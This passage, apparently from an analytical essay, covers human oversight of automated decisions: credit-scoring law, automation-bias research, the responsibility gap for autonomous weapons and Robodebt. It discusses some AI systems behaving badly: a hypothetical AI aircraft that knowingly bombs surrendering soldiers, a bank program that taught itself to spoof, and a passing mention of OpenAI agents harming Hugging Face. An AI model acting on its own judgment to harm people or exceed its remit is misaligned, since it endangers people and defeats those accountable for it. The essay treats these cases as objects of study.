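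The Wiesbaden court was worried that people could be left without an explanation from either company. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to. The lender might have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

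The CJEU went through the three conditions in Article 22. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Whether the score significantly affected OQ depended on what lenders did with it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It said any other reading would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

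A credit score may still be an automated decision even if a bank employee reads the file and signs the refusal. The judges did not need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had worked, because they were examining the score, which came before the signature. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The ruling made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated how companies use a score but not how an agency produces it. The CJEU left it to that court to apply the ruling. The judgment concerned only what information OQ could obtain and have corrected, and did not give her a loan or damages.

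This is almost the reverse of *Pintarich*, where the Australian majority held that there is no decision without a mental process. The CJEU treated a score as a decision even though nobody had thought about it. The difference makes some sense, because the Australian rule kept a tax office from being bound by a letter it had not intended, while the European rule kept a company from escaping its duties to a person it had assessed. OQ was much better protected than Pintarich, and she did not have to prove what any employee had been thinking.

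### How strongly is "strongly"?

The ruling makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use the score. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, and another refuses 60% because its staff phone the applicants and look at their payslips. The same score would be a decision when sent to the first bank but perhaps not when sent to the second, and SCHUFA may not know how either bank uses it. The CJEU did not set a percentage of refusals above which a score counts as a decision.

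A high rate of agreement with the software is also poor evidence of rubber-stamping. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores could not repay. A perfect loan officer would refuse those 970 and agree with the score 97% of the time, while an officer who refused everyone without reading anything would agree 100% of the time. To tell careful officers from careless ones, the bank would have to check whether they approve the 30 applicants who could repay, for instance by slipping in files with known errors and counting how many they catch.

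Under the SCHUFA ruling, the perfect officer's bank might still be "drawing strongly" on the score, because a low score nearly always leads to a refusal there too. That seems right for explanations, since an applicant turned down by a careful officer still needs to know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. Such reliance is a less convincing reason to prohibit the scoring, because a person did consider each file.

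The CJEU said more about explanations in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see. The broad outline SCHUFA gave OQ would probably not meet that standard.

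### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may let software make decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would allow such decisions under certain conditions, whereas Article 22 now prohibits them with some exceptions.

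The member states have been more cautious about the wording. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes an April compromise that kept the prohibition but loosened the exception for contracts, so that a company could rely on it even if a human could have made the decision. The draft mandate of June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), did the same. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states settled their negotiating position in October. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in mid-November.

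The change would affect when a person looks at the file of the woman in the earlier example, who wanted $10,000 to repair her roof. Her bank could argue that automatic refusals are necessary for its contracts, even though a loan officer could read the applications. It would still have to provide a human if she asked for one, but she would have to realise that something was wrong and complain before anyone could notice another customer's debts in her file.

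Another part of the package could make sham reviews harder to expose. According to Turki, companies would have more grounds to refuse a request for personal data if the person wanted it for a purpose other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. Most evidence of how a company reviews its decisions is in its own records. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposals to earlier cases and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position against its drivers.

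In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is similar to asking how strongly a lender draws on a score. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Brexit. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

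Companies in Britain can now let software make most significant decisions alone, though stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. Part 5 of the Act, *Data protection and privacy*, requires the company to tell people about such decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene and challenge the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, calls this a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy.

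The Act does not specify what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can set out in regulations which cases qualify. In March, the ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and its impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. According to commentary for employers published by Chambers, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

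A British bank has less need to pretend that a person decided, since it can openly leave most refusals to software. But it still gains by pretending, because the four safeguards do not apply if its officers' involvement counts as meaningful. A woman with somebody else's debts in her file would then lose her right under these rules to have a person review the refusal.

### The oversight duty in the AI Act

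Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without people, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The person overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

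These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on a new timetable in May. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Until December 2027, the GDPR remains a European bank's main legal reason to have a capable reviewer.

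Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This assumes that awareness helps, an assumption researchers have tested.

### What reviewers add

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the computer, or that their involvement be meaningful. Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often overrule it in the wrong cases.

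Green also objects that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who checks the results, and that official can become a moral crumple zone when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

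Some of the clearest evidence for automation bias comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of these wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
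|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so they measure the harm from bad advice and not the overall value of an AI system.

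Training may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the advice on the other three cases was sound, the errors presumably lowered scores by about twice that much on the cases that contained them.

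*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports an experiment for the European Commission's research centre. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

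None of these people was making a decision about a real person. The evidence from working officials is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a score that estimates the risk to the child. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores with the ones the software should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval.

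In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The staff reduced it to 9. This shows that they weren't rubber-stamping the algorithm's output, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

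The hotline staff had an important advantage over the radiologists and the doctors because they knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account. This gave them an independent reason to doubt the score. A loan officer who sees only the data that the software used is in a weaker position. But if she can phone the woman with the leaking roof, she may quickly learn that the debts belong to someone else. This is also a reason to take seriously the Dutch court's point that nobody had heard the Uber drivers.

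Even a good reviewer can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals and 50 of them are wrong. An officer catches 30 of the 50, which is much better than most of the radiologists did, but she also approves 38 of the 950 applicants whom the bank should have refused. There are now 58 mistakes, 20 that she missed and 38 that she added. The bank might think her review made things worse, even though it got loans for 30 people who should have had them.

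Results like this seem to be common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI system, and to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. So as credit scoring improves, a reviewer who only gives a second opinion on the same data will probably help less.

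Green's case is therefore strong against laws that require a reviewer and then assume that the review works. It is weaker against human review itself, because the experiments mostly measure accuracy, while Article 22 also gives people a chance to tell their side to somebody who can act on it. The useful question for a regulator is what a reviewer knows that the software does not, and what the reviewer can change that it cannot.

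### Three places for the loan officer

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) approach that question mathematically in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They use computability theory, the study of what machines can and cannot calculate, and in particular the oracle machine. This is an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source, called an oracle, a question, and continue with the answer. In their model, the oracle is a person.

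The software might ask the person questions that make no difference, so Chiodo and colleagues count only what they call real queries. In a real query, different answers leave different final results possible. If the software reaches the same refusal whatever the officer says, her answer was not a real query. Being able to stop the process without any result doesn't count as one either. They then distinguish three arrangements:

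- **Trivial monitoring:** The software makes no real queries. The person can let it finish or stop it. Mathematically, it computes a total function, meaning that every input already has a fixed result that doesn't depend on her.
- **Endpoint action:** The software makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a whole problem into a single question for the oracle.
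- **Involved interaction:** The software makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance. It can ask, calculate with the answer and ask again. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Their everyday example is a route planner. It can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start. In theory, a planner that asks twenty yes-or-no questions could instead list every possible outcome at the end and let the driver pick, but the list would have 1,048,576 entries. The oracle in the mathematics can read such a list instantly, which no real driver could do.

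The bank could use any of these arrangements for the roof loan:

| Arrangement | What the officer can do | What she can fairly answer for | What stays with the bank or its suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Release the refusal or stop it, but not grant the loan | Releasing a refusal that she could see was wrong | The refusal itself |
| Endpoint action | Look at the file and the recommendation, then grant or refuse | Her choice, if she had the time, information and authority to make it | Errors she could not see, and her workload |
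| Involved interaction | Answer questions along the way, such as whether each debt is the applicant's | The answers she gave | Which questions the software asked and what it did with the answers |

Under trivial monitoring, the officer can stop the refusal if she notices that some of the debts belong to a different address, but the woman still has no loan. It would be fair to criticise the officer for ignoring an obvious mistake, but not for the decision, which she had no power to make. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this arrangement cannot satisfy laws that require "meaningful" or "effective" oversight.

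As an endpoint, the officer can be responsible for the refusal only under certain conditions. Chiodo and colleagues cite four from Sterz and colleagues (2024): an overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the power to intervene, enough self-control to act on her own judgment, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. With four hundred files to clear in an eight-hour day, the officer has 72 seconds for each. If her screen shows only a low score, she could not find the other customer's debts even with more time. But if it lists the debts with their addresses and she has half an hour, missing the mismatch is partly her fault.

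In an involved interaction, the software might show her each debt with a question about whether it is the applicant's. If she answers yes without comparing the addresses, she has made a specific mistake, and there is a record of it. If the software includes no questions about the debts, whoever designed the questions made the mistake.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend this last arrangement where possible, because each question reveals something about how the software is working. But they think that the more the person and the software interact, the harder it inevitably becomes to say whose contribution caused a bad result.

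The problem seems small for a simple loan. Five yes-or-no questions have only 32 possible sets of answers, so the bank could run the software on all of them and see which answers led to the refusal. The problem becomes serious when each answer affects what the software asks next. If the officer had said that a debt was not the applicant's, the software might have asked her something new, and nobody knows how she would have replied. Even with a complete record, it could then be difficult to trace the outcome to a person's reasons and understanding, which is the aim of what researchers call meaningful human control.

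The classification, like the term "human in the loop", does not distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. An officer who clicks "refuse" on all four hundred files is formally an endpoint, because a different click would have produced a different result.

Chiodo and colleagues describe the SCHUFA case as an endpoint action that reverted to trivial monitoring. This may well be what happened at the banks, but the CJEU did not base its ruling on it, and the judges did not examine how any bank employee had reviewed a file. Chiodo and colleagues also suggest that an involved interaction could have kept SCHUFA from violating Article 22. That would be expensive for an agency that scores millions of people, and a company under pressure to save money could turn the interaction's questions into another formality that staff click through.

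A court still has to decide who pays when nobody can separate the contributions. Chiodo and colleagues find a possible model in British asbestos cases, where workers had breathed fibres at several workplaces and no one could tell which exposure had caused their cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. By analogy, the bank, the software company and the credit agency could each pay part of the woman's loss from a wrongful refusal.

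But within months, Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma, the cancer in those cases. Victims can now recover the full amount from any one responsible employer, who can then seek contributions from the others. The new rule would suit the woman better, because she could claim everything from the bank, and the bank could argue with the credit agency about who had mixed up the two customers.

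## Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap

A court that cannot separate a bank's mistake from a credit agency's can still order one of them to pay compensation. Compensation is less adequate when a machine unlawfully kills someone in a war, because the family will also want to know who was to blame. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to United Nations guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some philosophers argue that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of the deaths such weapons would cause.

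### How programmers lose control

The term "responsibility gap" became known through Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. The argument is short:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its makers and operators cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
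3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for some of what it does.

The operating instructions for an ordinary machine determine who has control of it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody using a candle expects that. A machine that changes its own behaviour after leaving the factory can't come with such instructions. Matthias imagines office lifts that learn the building's traffic patterns and strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them.

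Programmers have less control over a machine the more it learns for itself. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct any error in it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, they have to let it make mistakes, because that is how it improves. Matthias does not think giving up these machines is realistic, and wants morality and law to find a way to address the responsibility gap.

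The weak step in the argument is from "could not predict this event" to "is not responsible for it". The lift manufacturer could not have predicted the executive's long wait, but it knew that its lifts would make mistakes and could have programmed them never to leave anyone waiting more than five minutes. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a different point, though it is probably the main one for the executive.

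### Soldiers who had surrendered

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI system that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers are surrendering and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

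Blaming the programmers would be fair if they had been careless. But if they had warned the military that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the responsibility would pass to whoever sent it out. The more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what the programmers wrote. Sparrow, like List, compares the programmers to the parents of grown children.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An artillery officer knows that a shell may land in the wrong place and is responsible for the deaths if it does. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to today's guided weapons but not to one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence its choice without determining it, and at some point the officer would be punished for the weapon's decision.

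The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Like Himma, Sparrow thinks punishment makes sense only for something that can feel. The machine's suffering would also have to matter to us, so that if we punished it and it turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral agent, but its death would also matter as a soldier's does, and armies want robots so that they don't have to risk soldiers. Sparrow doubts that anyone will ever build such a machine.

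Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions that the adults in charge do not fully control, but is too young to be fully responsible for them. He expects AI weapons to stay in this position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He thinks it would be unfair to name an officer to take the blame. He therefore concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, whereas Matthias expects society to go on using learning machines.

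### Answering for a known risk

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in fifty flights in tests, and a commander sends out 200. She can't say which flights will go wrong, but she should expect about four. Although she did not choose the victims, she chose to launch the drones, and where, and how near to civilians. She can answer for that decision much as the artillery officer does. Schieman similarly argues that an autonomous weapon is a tool that can cause terrible things without being to blame for them, and that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to find the person who is to blame.

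This reply is weaker if the drone does something no test had suggested, because the commander might then have a good excuse. But Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave no one responsible. A well-tested drone that surprised its commander once in ten thousand flights would hardly fit that description.

Criminal law can leave no one responsible for a harm even when someone is morally responsible. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely reckless about her drones might not be guilty of a war crime under it. Another rule holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, but a drone can't commit a crime. The same difficulty would protect a bank whose program had taught itself to spoof.

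A state could also assign responsibility in advance, for instance by making an officer sign for each launch. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness has force if the officer is handed a weapon and told to sign, but much less if she has seen the test results, can limit where the weapon goes and is free to refuse. Alternatively, the designers, the testers, the officials who bought the weapon and the commander could each answer for their own part, while the state compensates the victims. As with the ferry company, these shares may not add up to full blame.

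*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects the idea that a machine could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. It argues that if the machine really decides, it is responsible, and if it doesn't, the decisions belong to the people who made the machine. This seems to overlook child soldiers, who make decisions for which they are not fully responsible. But it shows how much Sparrow's argument depends on the machine being like a child soldier rather than a very complicated landmine.

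The philosopher Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argued that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as judging their character, asking for their reasons and imposing sanctions, and that some of these remain possible when a machine is involved. After the bombing of the prisoners, people could demand an explanation from the air force and have the aircraft withdrawn, but this would not fully satisfy a family that wanted to see someone convicted.

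Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also writing in 2021, think that there are really four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved don't understand what happened well enough to explain their own part in it.
- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from the officials who used the system.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build and use the system don't know, or don't care enough about, what they ought to do to prevent harm.

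A public inquiry into the bombing could close the third gap without closing the first. Better training might close the fourth before anyone was killed. Because each gap needs a different remedy, distinguishing them is more useful to a government than arguing over whether "the" gap exists.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats usually call the remedy meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told a United Nations meeting in March that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have such control. But a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has some control, so the word "meaningful" needs explaining.

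In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions, which Matthias had also used.

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. A landmine fails because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A missile that homes in on military radars does better, but it still fails if it can't respond when a radar is beside a hospital and the commander would not have wanted to attack it there.

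The second condition is *tracing*, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. An engineer who knows the weapon well but thinks its victims are entirely the army's responsibility doesn't meet this condition, and neither does an officer who accepts the blame but doesn't understand how the weapon works.

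Neither condition requires anyone to approve each attack, and a weapon could fail both even if a person approved every shot. A weapon with nobody watching it could meet both if it was predictable enough and a commander who understood it had confined it to the right place.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that, according to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, the army had used a system called Lavender to pick out people to bomb in Gaza. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army let officers rely on its lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. The main check was that the target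 was a man, and one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful.

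If the officers are right, Lavender tracked the relevant reasons badly. The law of war allows an army to target enemy fighters but not civilians, whereas Lavender marked people whose data closely resembled a known militant's. The officers said these sometimes included police officers, rescue workers, people who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong. Checking that the target was a man could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man listed because he shared a militant's name.

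Lavender also shows a problem with the tracking condition. The officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. If commanders chose those numbers, the bombing followed their reasons quite closely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that only morally relevant reasons count, but then people who disagree about whether an attack was justified will also disagree about whether anyone controlled it.

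Tracing gives a clearer result. The officer with 20 seconds could not know why Lavender had picked a name, so there is little basis for tracing a death to him. But the commanders who approved the lists knew roughly how often the lists were wrong, and they decided how much checking to require. The shortage of time also seems to have been avoidable, since the officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, and sixty targets at 20 seconds each take only twenty minutes. On this account there was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because people with enough knowledge and authority chose to run the risk.

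The military says an analyst studied each case independently. If so, both conditions could well have been met. The two accounts differ over what an analyst did between seeing a name and approving a strike, and outsiders can't settle that without the military's records.

Under either account, there was a human in the loop. Sparrow foresaw this problem when he discussed fighter pilots whose computers would mark aircraft on a screen as friend or foe. The pilot would still decide whether to fire, but Sparrow asked whether we could hold the pilot responsible if the computer had mislabeled an aircraft. He also thought militaries would stop requiring human approval, because battles are getting faster, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and an army that keeps people in the loop may lose to one that doesn't.

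### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States does not require a human in the loop. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand afterwards.

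The directive also requires realistic testing, and a weapon has to stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before anyone develops them and again before troops use them. A rule requiring a human in the loop would give different results:

| System | Under a rule requiring a human in the loop | Under the directive |
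|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches | Banned | Allowed, normally without the senior review |
| A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks them by itself | Banned | Allowed if it passes the tests and the senior review |
| Software that lists people for an officer to approve in 20 seconds | Allowed | Outside the senior review, because the software does not fire anything |

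The ship's gun is a good argument for the American approach, since a sailor who had to approve every shot might be too slow to save the ship. The directive comes closer than the stricter rule to the test used in tracking and tracing, which is whether a person who understands the weapon has set sensible limits on it. But the department decides for itself what is "appropriate", and it can rewrite the directive at any time.

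This mattered in early 2026, during a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" clauses into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled it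 a supply chain risk.

"Human involvement" can mean very little, so the two sides may be further apart than they sound. A commander who launches a drone and then stops supervising it was involved. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head, published a clause saying that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive requires human judgment but not human control over each attack, so the clause may rule out little, and a new policy could narrow it further.

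Anthropic was in the position of Sparrow's programmer, who knows that the weapon may attack the wrong people. On Sparrow's account, it could have sold the models with a clear warning and left the responsibility to the Pentagon, but it chose not to supply them for autonomous weapons. The lawsuits that followed were mainly about whether the government had unlawfully punished the company, which judges can decide without ruling on how much human control a weapon needs.

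### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The central question is whether a person must always oversee the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can exercise their judgment beforehand. The chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put this question to delegates at one consultation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

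The draft that the group considered at its last session, in the week of 31 August 2026, leaned towards the second answer. It listed what control should consist of, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026):

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
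- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets or mission
- a way to switch the weapon off

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each attack. The limits would help with both tracking and tracing, because a commander can understand a weapon much better if it can attack only three radars in one valley before noon.

Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control". By the last day, delegates were discussing "control and human judgment", a United Nations transcript shows, which leaves room for control by something other than a person. Turkey stated for the record that this wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. The group adopted its report by consensus that evening, 4 September. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes and that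 important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. Russia said there that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross thought even the earlier draft too weak, because it did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Sparrow's example is such an attack, and a ban would deal with it without anyone having to decide whom to blame. The ICRC would also let autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target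 while it carries troops, but it might be full of civilians again by the time the weapon finds it.

The full conference of member states ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that 98 states supported or were open to one, but the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". Since the group had already agreed on the elements of a text in September, the Red Cross and the campaigners had reason to be disappointed.

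Even a binding treaty on these lines would probably not cover Lavender. In den Bosch told delegates that their definition depends on what a system can do, and covers those that can identify, select and attack targets themselves. Lavender, as the officers described it, only produced names, and people approved the strikes and dropped the bombs. An army could therefore keep such a system outside the treaty by leaving an officer in the loop for 20 seconds.

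## Robodebt: automation as an institution's policy

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used tax records and a simple formula to demand repayment from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, many of whom owed nothing. The government expected the scheme, which Australians call Robodebt, to save money largely by taking officials out of the process. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations.

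Nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen what its agents did to Hugging Face. Robodebt's software had many faults, but officials had planned its central calculation. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had doubted that this calculation was lawful.

### Twenty-six equal fortnights

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no work. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare service. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker, but they did not have to give more than a total for the financial year. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme combined the two sets of records:

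1. A computer compared the employer's total with the income the person had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, the person got a letter telling them to go online and explain.
3. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
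4. It recalculated the person's benefit as if they had earned the averaged amount every fortnight, and demanded the difference.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13. (All sums here are in Australian dollars.) He truthfully reports that he is earning nothing. To keep the example simple, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 in a fortnight.

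| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |

The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to $6,435. He owes nothing, but the government wants back all but $65 of the benefits he received.

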